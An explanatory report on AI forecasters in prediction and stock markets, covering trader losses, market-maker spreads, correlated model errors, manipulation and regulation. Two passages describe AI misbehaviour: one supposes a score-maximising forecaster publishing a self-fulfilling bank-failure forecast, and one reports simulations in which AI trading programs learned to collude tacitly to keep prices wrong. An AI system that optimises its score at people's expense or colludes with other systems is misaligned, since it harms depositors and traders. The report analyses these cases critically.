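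FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5, whose training data ran to May 2026, on questions that it dated to late April and May, so the model might have remembered some outcomes. To check, FutureSearch first asked it about five hard-to-guess events from that May, including the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and the model got all five wrong. FutureSearch also compared the model's lead over its rivals across questions. If the model remembered outcomes, its lead should have been largest on questions that resolved soon after its training ended, but it was smaller on those. FutureSearch concedes that the model may still have benefited from knowing the spring's news better than older models did, which could have helped it search for the right things.

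Researchers can bring hindsight into a backtest even without a language model. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a statistical model that was trained on market data from the 1980s and adjusted the portfolios of real fund managers from 1990 to 2020. It would have beaten 93% of them and added an average of $17.1 million a quarter to their returns. But managers in 1990 did not have today's machine-learning methods. If they had, they would have competed for the same profits, and much of the $17.1 million would probably have disappeared.

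The safest way to test an AI forecaster is to record its forecasts before the outcomes are known, as FutureSearch did with its stock portfolio. After a year, FutureSearch had only one result, which could have been due to luck.

### Looking for an effect on prices

AI forecasters already affect trading in the sense that some traders consult them. FutureSearch has an account on Kalshi and has sold stock forecasts to customers, some of whom presumably traded on them. Moving stock prices would be a much larger effect. General Motors was worth $50.7 billion in August 2025, so a few small investors acting on a forecast would not have visibly changed its price.

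Profits also would not show whether AI forecasts move prices. A trader can make money without moving the price, by buying a few shares and waiting for other traders to reach the same conclusion. A large fund can move the price by trading on a bad forecast and still lose money.

As on prediction markets, researchers would need to link the forecasts to particular trades. They have done something similar with company filings. According to Alpha Architect, a 2023 paper by Sipeng Zeng and Kuo Zhou studied whether reading a filing affected what a hedge fund held. It matched funds' quarterly holdings with records of which filings they had opened on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator. A company that sells AI forecasts has similar records of what its customers looked up and when.

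Such a company could also run an experiment. FutureSearch, for example, could have released its forecasts for a random half of the S&P 500 in August and for the other half in September. If prices in the first group had moved toward its valuations during August and prices in the second had not, that would have been good evidence that the forecasts affected prices. But FutureSearch had only a few small customers, so the experiment would most likely have found no detectable difference.

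## Are ordinary investors likely to lose?

Ordinary investors are likely to lose money on prediction markets. Most people who trade there do, and did before AI forecasters could compete with skilled humans. More AI forecasters would probably make trading more expensive just after news breaks, but they would also correct wrong prices sooner, which helps people who trade later. People who buy shares and hold them for years face much less risk.

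### Contracts and shares

If one person buys a "yes" contract at 62 cents and another buys "no" at 38 cents, they have put in a dollar between them and the winner collects that dollar, so one gains what the other loses. On Kalshi, the person who accepted the offer also pays a fee of 1.65 cents, and the person who posted it pays 0.41 cents. Traders as a group therefore lose the fees, about 2 cents on this trade. If AI forecasters make a profit, the other traders together lose that amount as well as the fees.

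The average trader can't get richer by betting on prediction markets, but the loss may be worth it to some people. Someone whose wages depend on a government contract could buy "yes" on a government shutdown as a kind of insurance, and plenty of people enjoy betting.

Shareholders can all gain at once, because companies earn profits. Traders compete only over who does better or worse than the market as a whole. If shares return 7% in a year, an index-fund investor gets nearly all of it, however good the AI forecasters are, because the fund seldom trades. Someone who switches stocks twice a month and loses 0.2% to better-informed traders each time ends up with about 2%. Even then, as Silverman and colleagues point out, few stocks become worthless, while a losing prediction-market contract always does. The warning about ordinary investors is therefore serious for prediction markets, milder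 for people who trade stocks often, and nearly irrelevant for people who hold an index fund.

### How informed traders raise everyone's costs

Adverse selection hurts market makers first, but they can pass the cost on. A simple version of a model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985 shows how.

A contract is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60 cents, and the market maker doesn't know which. A share m of the traders know the value from a forecast. They buy if the contract is worth 60 cents and sell if it is worth 40. The rest are casual traders who buy or sell at random.

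If the contract is worth 60 cents, the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 40 cents, that probability is only (1 − m)/2. A purchase is therefore a sign that the contract is worth 60 cents, and the chance that it is rises from one half to (1 + m)/2. To break even, the market maker has to charge what the contract is worth on average when somebody wants to buy it:

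Fair selling price = 60 × (1 + m)/2 + 40 × (1 − m)/2 = 50 + 10m cents

The same reasoning gives a fair buying price of 50 − 10m cents.

| Share of informed traders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Spread | Casual trader's average loss | Informed trader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 cents | 49 cents | 2 cents | 1 cent | 9 cents |
| 30% | 53 cents | 47 cents | 6 cents | 3 cents | 7 cents |
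| 50% | 55 cents | 45 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The market maker earns no profit in any of these cases. Casual traders pay for the informed traders' profits through the wider spread, so a person can lose money because of AI forecasters without trading with one.

But the market maker also learns from each trade. Suppose half the traders are informed and the contract is worth 60 cents. Once there have been three more purchases than sales, which takes six trades on average, the market maker can be 96% sure of the higher value, and it buys at 58 cents and sells at 59.8, a spread of 1.8 cents. If only 10% of traders are informed, the spread is still about 2 cents after six trades, and the market maker has learned little about the contract's value. A casual trader does worse in the market with more informed traders if they arrive early, but slightly better if they arrive late, and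 that advantage grows as trading continues.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) cites research that identified a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket and found that prices tended to become more accurate after they traded.

But the model covers only one piece of news. In a real market, news keeps arriving, and the spread can widen again each time. Casual traders can also stop trading, which raises the share of informed traders and widens the spread for those who stay. If all traders were informed, the market maker would sell at 60 cents and buy at 40, and nobody could make money by trading.

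### Who has been losing

Between November 2022 and October 2025, 70.8% of Polymarket's 1.4 million users lost money, according to an early version of Akey and colleagues' paper cited in Edelstein's *Study* (2026). *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an Investments & Wealth Review interview with three of the same researchers, is somewhat more favorable, reporting that about 40% of users made a profit. On Kalshi, perhaps only about a quarter of users do. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged that losers outnumber winners by nearly three to one.

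Silverman and colleagues found that almost half of the two million Polymarket accounts active since the start of 2025 had won or lost less than $10. But more than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as had won that much.

A few accounts take most of the profits, but that doesn't necessarily show skill, because a few accounts also do most of the trading. The top 1% of Polymarket accounts make up 79.2% of the money traded, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, and someone who bets a thousand times as much as a hobbyist will win or lose far more even without skill. Edelstein concludes from the early version of the paper that the winners are not just lucky. The later version by Akey and colleagues is more cautious. It finds that traders who do well in one month are only modestly more likely to do well in the next, and that even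 this may result from which traders stay in the sample.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* has the clearest comparison of casual and heavy traders. It covers Kalshi's election markets from October 4 to November 5, 2024:

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
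| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

A single result explains much of the loss in the first row. People who traded once had mostly backed Kamala Harris, and they would probably have made a large profit if she had won. The next two rows are better evidence because both groups had put somewhat more money on Donald Trump than on Harris in the presidential contracts, yet still lost almost 10% across all the election markets.

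### Accepting prices, and betting on long shots

People who accept quoted prices (takers) do worse than people who post their own (makers). In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, jonbecker calculates that takers lost 1.12% relative to fair odds across 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025, and makers gained the same. The typical Polymarket user has never posted an offer, and according to Edelstein, a user who only posts offers is nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepts them.

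The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that wants tighter regulation, estimates that takers on Kalshi lost a total of $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026. It counts all takers as ordinary users, but some are professionals or bots. If those made money, ordinary takers lost more than the estimate. Sports account for $371.6 million of the total. Even very good forecasters can improve only slightly on the market price for a football game, so AI forecasters may pose the least threat in sports markets, where ordinary people lose the most.

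The institute argues that prediction markets are worse for customers than other gambling, and cites a study in which the median user lost 8% of the money staked, compared with 5% at a sportsbook. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis that found Polymarket users losing at about the same rate as online gamblers. The loss rate is lower in the institute's own data, where takers lost $583.5 million, or 1.8% of the $32 billion traded. Even if only half of the amount traded was their own money, they lost less than 4% of it, while the average Nevada slot machine keeps 6.55%. The median user's loss rate can still be much higher than the overall rate, because small traders lose a larger share of their stakes.

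Long shots are an especially bad buy. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. In jonbecker's data, which count every trade, contracts priced at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost about 16%. It is hard for other traders to profit from this by betting against long shots. A trader who bets against a 5-cent contract puts up 95 cents to make 0.82 cents on average, and a taker's fee would use up 0.33 cents of that.

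Bürgi and colleagues also report that the average Kalshi contract returned about −20%. This is far from jonbecker's 1.12% because the two figures are averaged differently. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 5 cents but is worth 2. Its buyer loses 60%, while the person who paid 95 cents for "no" gains about 3%. The average of the two returns is about −28%, even though together the two people neither gained nor lost money.

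On Polymarket, the bias toward overpaying for long shots is less certain. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe examined 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar. However, the margin of error includes zero, and when each event counts equally, regardless of how much was traded on it, long shots made a profit of 4.1%. In sports, they were profitable by both measures. More experienced traders also had losses, so experience alone doesn't seem to stop people from overpaying.

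Most of this evidence predates good AI forecasters. The Kalshi election data end in November 2024, Bürgi and colleagues' data in April 2025, and Edelstein's in October 2025, when bots were still clearly behind Metaculus's Pros. Ordinary traders were evidently already losing money without AI's involvement. To find out whether AI has increased their losses, researchers would need to follow casual traders' returns through 2026, which has become harder on Kalshi. The data company Dune closed public access to its detailed records of Kalshi trades on May 15, two days after the sports business site Sportico used them to report large losses on parlays. The Roosevelt Institute says the data now cost $40,000. Dune denies that the closure was related to the article.

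### Could AI help ordinary investors instead?

FutureSearch's forecast cost $8, more than the typical user's average Polymarket trade of $6.50. But if ChatGPT and Claude soon forecast as well as top humans, as Alexander expects, a hobbyist could get excellent forecasts for the price of a subscription.

The profits would still be tiny. On the budget contract from the earlier example, with an edge of 3.31 cents after costs, someone staking $6.50 would make about 50 cents on average. The edge would also shrink as other people got the same forecast. In the spread model, an informed trader makes 9 cents per contract when 10% of traders are informed, 5 cents when half are, and nothing when everybody is. Giving everyone an AI forecaster would still protect hobbyists from losing to informed traders.

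Hobbyists' main problem may be the prices they pay rather than bad forecasting. Silverman and colleagues report that the accounts Della Vedova classified as ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots did, but lost tens of millions of dollars because they bought late and at bad prices. A better forecast would help them only if they refused to pay more than a contract was worth.

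The most useful advice from an AI would often be not to trade. *Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, by howgamblingworks, gives the example of a coin flip priced fairly at 50 cents. After the fee, the customer risks $51.75 to win $48.25, an expected loss of 3.4%. An AI that confirms the price is fair has therefore shown that the bet is bad, provided the customer understands that a fair price means a loss after the fee. But a forecast that is wrong by a few percentage points can make a losing bet look profitable, as the budget example showed.

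Hobbyists could also use AI to post offers, as "makers" do, instead of accepting them. Makers' results look good, but many makers are professionals who would probably do well anyway. Investments & Wealth Review reports that the biggest losers also post offers. Hobbyists who can't watch the news all day are especially exposed to adverse selection, in which better-informed traders accept their outdated offers.

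### Bots for sale and fake exchanges

People who sell trading bots to the public deserve suspicion. Every copy they sell creates another competitor, so someone with a profitable bot would usually earn more by keeping it private.

Some exchanges are fake as well. IntelFusions' *Russian-speaking scam crews clone Polymarket to trap bettors* (2026) summarizes research by the security firm Recorded Future on three groups that rent out imitation prediction markets to other criminals. The operators can set each victim's chance of winning and then block withdrawals, so forecasting well doesn't protect a victim. One group's records list about $11 million in deposits between May and September 2026, though nobody has verified this figure. Its manuals explain how to create an artificial influencer who shows off winning bets, and its software uses language models to chat with victims.

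### The rules in December 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for futures and similar contracts, regulates registered American exchanges. It classifies event contracts as swaps, a type of financial derivative, rather than as gambling, so an exchange can operate nationwide without a gambling license from each state. An exchange can also list a new contract without prior review by certifying that the contract follows the rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains.

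On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on which contracts it may prohibit. Federal law lets it ban contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2024 the agency had proposed to ban all such contracts automatically. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) reports that it will now judge them individually, and that a contract will count as involving war, for example, only if an event in the war decides the payout. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so it will not apply until 2027. KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) warned that, under the draft, people could already be trading a contract by the time the CFTC decided against it.

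That rule governs what people can bet on. One day earlier, the CFTC proposed another on how exchanges treat small customers. It would restrict advertising, influencers who don't disclose that they are paid, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds, and credit card deposits. The agency cited the growing number of ordinary people trading. Gayed reports that 1.55 million accounts traded sports contracts in December 2025. The public has 60 days to comment, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026), so none of these protections is in force yet.

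The proposal also covers customers who deal directly with an exchange and its clearinghouse, which holds the money and pays the winners. Futures traders usually go through a broker, which has its own legal duties toward them. InGame points out that direct customers arguably fall into a gap in the regulations. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, has said the agency needs to work out which protections these customers are missing.

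The CFTC finished a rule in November that requires exchanges to report event contracts much as they report futures, starting on January 29, 2027, and to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This could help investigators connect several accounts to one person, but the rule won't show customers whether they are trading against a hobbyist, a trading firm or an AI forecaster.

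Automated trading is legal. In 2020 the CFTC adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but these are aimed at malfunctioning or disorderly systems, not at bots that take people's money by forecasting well. Neither Gayed nor CoinLab mentions any limit on bots in the December proposal, or any requirement to label them.

### Arguments about what to do

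Restricting promotion can protect people before they lose anything. Silverman and colleagues describe social media posts that present prediction markets as a side job for young people struggling with rent and student loans, but the data show that trading is a poor way to earn that money. Banning credit card deposits would also make it harder for people to lose borrowed money. However, such rules do nothing for the people who still trade, and fake exchanges will ignore them. Fewer casual traders would also leave less money for others to win, which would hurt professionals and exchanges, but that hardly justifies encouraging hobbyists to make losing trades.

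Better disclosure would leave people free to bet. The Roosevelt Institute complains that ordinary users receive little information about who they are betting against. Exchanges already have the data to publish the share of their customers who lose money, broken down by how often they trade. Labeling bots would be harder to do well, because a label would warn customers about a market maker's bot that may be offering a fair price, but miss a person who consults an AI forecaster and then places an order by hand. Statistics on losses seem more useful, although people who think they are better than average may ignore them.

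Limits on automated trading would address the problem more directly. An exchange could delay by a few seconds every order that accepts an existing offer, which would give people and slower market makers time to cancel their offers after news. Market makers could then quote narrower spreads, because they would be less likely to trade at outdated prices. But the delay would hardly affect an AI forecaster that researches a question for five minutes. A complete ban on bots would remove many of the best offers along with the dangerous traders, and in the model, wrong prices last longer when fewer traders are informed. It would also be nearly impossible to stop people from asking an AI for a forecast and then placing the trade themselves.

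Another option is to cap how much anyone can bet, which protects people from ruin and makes the market less attractive to professionals. PredictIt, an older exchange, allowed each trader to put only $850 into a contract. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* reports that this cap made the market less accurate. In the last month of the 2024 presidential race, PredictIt had a Brier score of 0.219 (lower is better), while four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. This is only one race, and any market that gave Trump a lower chance would look worse in hindsight. Still, traders plausibly put less work into correcting a price when they can earn little from it. Capping only new or inexperienced customers might avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

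Several states want to treat the exchanges as gambling businesses. They have sent cease-and-desist orders and gone to court, where one of the main disputes is whether event contracts are swaps. State gambling law would bring licensing, age limits and restrictions on parlays, though the rules would vary by state. It might also change who sets the odds. Sportsbooks set their own prices, take a cut, and sometimes turn away customers who win too much, which helps keep informed traders out. Exchanges let informed traders in, and casual customers pay for them through the spread. In October the CFTC proposed to write into its rules that it has "exclusive jurisdiction" over these markets (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). If that view prevails in court, the states will not be able to apply their gambling laws to the exchanges, and ordinary traders will depend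 on whatever protections the CFTC adopts.

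## Would prices stay reliable if AI did most of the trading?

Prices would probably become more accurate in small and neglected markets, where few people now do research. They would also go wrong in new ways, because AI forecasters often read the same sources and make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have studied a prediction market in which AI forecasters do most of the trading, so the evidence comes from simulations, economic theory and tests of models' answers.

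### How AI could improve prices

A price can stay wrong as long as correcting it would cost a trader more than the trade would earn. In the earlier budget example, the fee and half the two-cent spread come to about 2.7 cents per contract. Suppose only 100 contracts are for sale at the wrong price. Research that costs $8 adds another 8 cents per contract, so a trader who wants a profit will ignore any error smaller than about 10.7 cents. If the research costs 80 cents, the smallest error worth correcting falls to about 3.5 cents.

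Prices would improve most on questions that few people study, like the 2024 House races in which a simple model based on polls beat Kalshi's prices. An exchange could list contracts on thousands of local elections and court cases, and AI forecasters could give each one a sensible price on its first day.

Prices would also go stale less often. If a government loses its majority at three in the morning, a price set by people may not move until they wake up. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, says AI can shorten the time between information and action, which may make markets more efficient in normal times. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* also says AI could make markets more efficient. Both describe a potential gain rather than a measured one.

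### A hundred forecasters with the same mistake

Averaging forecasts works because mistakes tend to cancel out, but similar mistakes cancel out less. Suppose that n forecasters have no bias on average, that each one's errors have variance s², and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Then:

Variance of the average's error = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

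This variance is the mean over all n² pairings of the forecasters' errors. The n pairings of a forecaster's error with itself contribute s² each, and the other n(n − 1) contribute r × s² each. Adding forecasters shrinks the second term in the brackets but doesn't change r.

If a single forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average is typically off by this much:

| Number of forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
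|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |

When r is 0.6, a hundred forecasters are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and the last ninety add almost nothing.

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors that 15 small models made when estimating quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but a few questions with extreme answers inflated this, and more robust measures gave 0.64–0.67. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families, so a trader may gain little by combining several companies' models.

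Voting has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The study is a poor guide to the best AI forecasters, though, because it tested small models without research tools on questions with known answers.

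In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models with live web search to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. The models agreed on the outcome of 76.0% of the matches, but on average they were right about 63.9%. A majority vote of the models got 68 matches right, one fewer than the best model and one more than always backing the bookmaker's favorite. On whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals, the vote did worse than the average model.

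Wang and colleagues describe this as herding, but good forecasters would often agree too, so the agreement is only limited evidence of shared mistakes. If a team has a 64% chance of winning, six forecasters who know the exact odds will all pick it, and they will be right 64% of the time. Each model predicted only 8 to 14 draws, when 27 occurred, but good forecasters would pick few draws too, because a draw is seldom the most likely result of a match. Picks also don't show how confident a model is. *WorldCupArena* (2026), a separate study with a similar name, points out that a 45% forecast and a 90% forecast count the same if only the pick matters.

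*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models in four setups each, and all 28 combinations picked Portugal to win a group that Colombia won. Overall, they picked 91.1% of group winners correctly, which works out to about 30 wrong picks, 28 of them Portugal. Portugal may well have been the best pick, but asking all 28 would still have revealed no more about that group than asking one.

Unlike a vote, a market can correct a shared mistake, because a trader who notices it can bet against it. But correcting it may take a lot of money. If everyone bets the Kelly amount and there are no costs, the price settles at the average of their forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. Suppose AI forecasters with 95% of the money forecast 46%, and people with the other 5% correctly forecast 38%. The price will be 45.6 cents. The people will make money on average, but they will typically need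 about 60 such contracts, one after another, to double their funds, and even then the price of the next one will be less than half a cent lower.

A rich trader could correct the price much sooner and would have good reason to look for such errors. A forecaster that makes different mistakes from everyone else can be worth more to a trader than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes. Competition for profits should therefore push some firms to build unusual systems. It is hard to say whether enough firms would do so, since pooling all 274 of Metaculus's summer bots gave a worse forecast than pooling the best ten.

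### Traders who read the price

Many AI forecasters look up the market price while they research a question, and some seem to get much of their accuracy that way. This makes sense for each forecaster, because the price often reflects information it missed. But a forecaster that only repeats the price adds no new information to it.

Suppose a contract is worth 60 cents and a careless trader pushes the price up to 70. A bot's own research points to 60%, but the bot gives 80% of the weight to the market price, so its forecast is 68%. The 2-cent gap between the forecast and the price is smaller than the cost of trading, about 2.5 cents at that price, so the bot doesn't trade. A thousand bots like it wouldn't trade either, and an observer might take the lack of selling as a sign that 70 cents was right.

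Somebody therefore has to do independent research and make money from it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, research would earn nothing, so nobody would pay for it, and then prices could not reflect the information. They concluded that prices have to stay wrong by enough to cover the research costs of the people who correct them.

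Cheap AI research should reduce this unavoidable error. In the budget market, a trader could make about $13 from the mispriced contracts after fees but before research costs. If a forecast costs $8, only one researcher can expect to cover that cost, because two with equal chances of trading first would expect to make $6.50 each. At 80 cents per forecast, sixteen can. But if the sixteen use similar systems, together they provide less information than two independent researchers would.

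AI may also discourage people from gathering unpublished information. Suppose a trader pays $5,000 for a private poll of members of parliament and starts buying. If bots notice the unusual purchases and raise the price within seconds, the trader can buy only a few contracts at the old price and may not recover the $5,000. A trader who loses money this way won't commission another poll. Prices could then reflect published information almost instantly but contain less new information.

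This loss is probably modest, because newspapers, pollsters and statistical agencies collect most of the relevant information for reasons unrelated to trading. Anyone who badly needs an accurate price can also pay for it, for example by funding a market maker that expects to lose money to well-informed traders. A bigger danger is that casual traders will leave. Their losses pay for much of the research, and if they stopped trading, even 80 cents might be too much to spend on a forecast.

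### False reports, false prices and forecasts that come true

People can mislead AI traders that read the internet by posting false information there. In *Good AI, bad for banks?*, Kerbl (2025) worked through four scenarios and identified market manipulation through deepfakes as a key concern in the one with moderate AI progress. This is his judgment about what could happen.

A trader who knows about this risk may still choose not to check whether a report is true. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents when a report appears. It is worth 90 cents if the report is true and 40 if it is false, and 80% of such reports are true. The contract is worth 80 cents on average, so a bot that buys immediately makes an average of 20 cents per contract before fees, even though it pushes the price the wrong way one time in five. If many bots use the same sources, they will all buy on the same false reports at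 once.

A false report about an event doesn't usually change the event, so the price should recover once somebody checks the report. Whoever checks first can profit by selling to the bots that didn't. Until then, the price misleads anyone who looks it up for information.

Someone could also mislead AI forecasters by moving the price directly. In the budget market, a trader could buy every contract on sale below 46 cents for $309. If the contracts were really worth 40 cents each, the trader would lose about $29 on average, which is not much for a campaign that wants a headline about its improving chances. AI trading could make this cheaper if the systems rely heavily on the price, or more expensive if they do their own research, because they would then sell to the manipulator until the price came back down.

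Critics cited in *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?* (Horvitz, 2026) say that prediction markets can reward manipulation and insider knowledge. A trader with a large bet on something that a few people control, such as the date of an announcement, has a reason to influence those people. This problem predates AI, but cheap AI forecasts would make it practical to have markets on many more small events, which are easier to influence.

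Forecasts can also change events when nobody intends it. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers stay calm, but a 98% chance if a widely trusted forecaster predicts a collapse and they rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate if published, but the 10% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09, while the 98% forecast has a better one of about 0.02. A system designed only to get the best score, and able to predict its own influence, would publish the 98% forecast, even though doing so would probably cause the bank to fail.

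Harford reports a similar objection from Carissa Véliz, that the only way to be sure where people will be tomorrow is to make them go there. An outcome is easier to predict when the forecaster can cause it, so rewarding accuracy can also reward control. The objection is strongest when the company making a forecast also has power over the people the forecast is about.

Most forecasts do little or nothing to make themselves come true. A market price has no effect on a hurricane, and few people would notice a single bot's forecast about a bank. Some forecasts also make themselves less likely to come true. For example, a warning that a ceasefire is about to collapse may bring the negotiators back. The danger of self-fulfilling forecasts would grow if the public came to trust one set of AI-driven prices. For events like bank runs, it might be wiser to give the forecast only to regulators.

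### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Prices could also stay wrong if AI traders know the right price but limit their trading to keep the market from reaching it. Suppose two traders know that a contract is worth 60 cents. It starts at 50 cents, the price rises by one cent for every 100 contracts they buy between them, and both pay the final price for all their contracts. If each buys 350 contracts, the price reaches 57 cents and each makes $10.50. If each buys only 250, the price stops at 55 cents, further from the contract's true value, but each makes $12.50.

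Either one could make $14 by buying 350 while the other held back, so the arrangement should break down unless the traders have an agreement or a way to punish cheating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple AI traders could sustain such an arrangement without any agreement. In the paper's simulations, several programs knew what an asset was worth and learned by trial and error how much to trade, but could not communicate. Other simulated traders bought and sold at random or without regard to the asset's value, and a market maker set the price. The programs learned to trade less than competitors normally would, which raised their profits and made prices less accurate.

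The programs did this in two ways. First, when there was little random trading and prices were slow to reflect the asset's value, they learned to all trade aggressively for a while after a sharp price move. This cut everyone's profits to roughly what they would have earned by competing, which made cheating unprofitable.

In noisier markets, the programs could not distinguish price moves caused by a rival from those caused by random traders. They still avoided trading aggressively, but this time because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading makes profits vary more, and programs often dropped it after one unlucky result, so they never learned that it was good on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

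Who loses money depends on how noisy the market is. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein explains that in quiet markets the profits come mainly from investors who ignore information about value, such as ordinary people who trade on price patterns. In noisy markets, the profits come from people who trade more or less at random.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton researchers say there wasn't one. That would matter in court, but the price is wrong with or without an agreement.

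The simulations may not resemble real trading, which is a more serious problem. All the programs used the same learning method and settings, and all were given the asset's value, while AI forecasters have to estimate a probability. Dou and colleagues call their study a qualitative proof of concept. They argue that no program would benefit from upgrading to a better method, because rivals would do the same and everyone's profits would vanish. That argument is less convincing for a prediction market, where a newcomer with a better system has no existing profits to lose.

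Systems built on language models may also behave differently. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated both kinds of AI. Programs that learned by trial and error, much like those of Dou and colleagues, coordinated closely but were prone to something like bank runs. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior was varied and hard to predict. Varied behavior would make it harder for AI forecasters to hold back together and would make their errors less alike. But the simulated task was not trading, so the results are only weak evidence of how language models would behave on an exchange.

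### What financial regulators have observed

Regulators have warned for several years that AI traders could all act alike. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body, said that using the same models and data could make trading more correlated and worsen market stress, Investment Executive reported.

They have observed much milder effects so far. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as autonomous agents, in ways that threatened the financial system (Insurance Journal, 2026). The bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* adds that the risks would probably grow, perhaps quickly. In June, Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

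In September, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, cited a survey from this year in which 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Because this includes recommendations, the share that lets AI trade alone may be well below 5%. Lagarde also mentioned AI traders that learned to collude, but those were in simulated markets.

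The most recent warnings, from November, are also mostly about what could happen. A Bank of England committee considered what might happen if many AI agents reacted to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, said AI agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). An ECB study found that financial firms increasingly rely on a few AI providers, and can share risks even when they use the technology for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

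Bots reacting to the same news could cause a sell-off in a small prediction market. Suppose buyers are offering to take 200 contracts at 39 cents, 500 at 37 and 1,000 at 30. If one bot sells 150 contracts after bad news, it gets 39 cents each. If ten bots read the same headline and each sells 150, the price drops to 30. Bots that treat the price as evidence may then lower their own forecasts and sell too, without any further news.

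Prediction markets have some protection against such spirals. A buyer who has paid for a contract in full can hold it until the event, and the payout doesn't depend on earlier prices. Lenders can't force that buyer to sell, as they can with someone who bought shares with borrowed money. The people most at risk are those who sell during the panic and those who mistake the panic price for a forecast.

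The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden suggests that markets may also need automatic limits or "kill switches" that stop trading if faulty AI causes a meltdown. Adrian warns that such tools may work less well in fragmented markets. Prediction markets are fragmented, so a pause on Kalshi would not stop people from trading on the same event on Polymarket, and nobody could correct Kalshi's price until the pause ended.

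## Could Russia, China or another rival gain from better forecasting systems?

Russia and China could probably build AI forecasters about as good as the best public ones, and their governments would gain something from using them. A small lead over other countries would be worth much less, because a slightly better forecast seldom changes a decision. A more immediate danger is that people with access to military secrets seem to be using them to place public bets, which any government can watch.

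Experts quoted by the news agency AFP have warned that Russia or China could build better forecasting systems than the West. The warning depends on three claims: that better forecasts lead to better decisions, that rivals can build the systems, and that being ahead would give them a real advantage.

### What intelligence agencies learned from forecasting tournaments

Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* traces state forecasting back to the Shang kings of ancient China, whose specialists answered questions about war and harvests by reading the cracks in heated bones. Governments only began measuring the accuracy of forecasts much later. Harford says Tetlock became interested in the subject in the 1980s because highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going.

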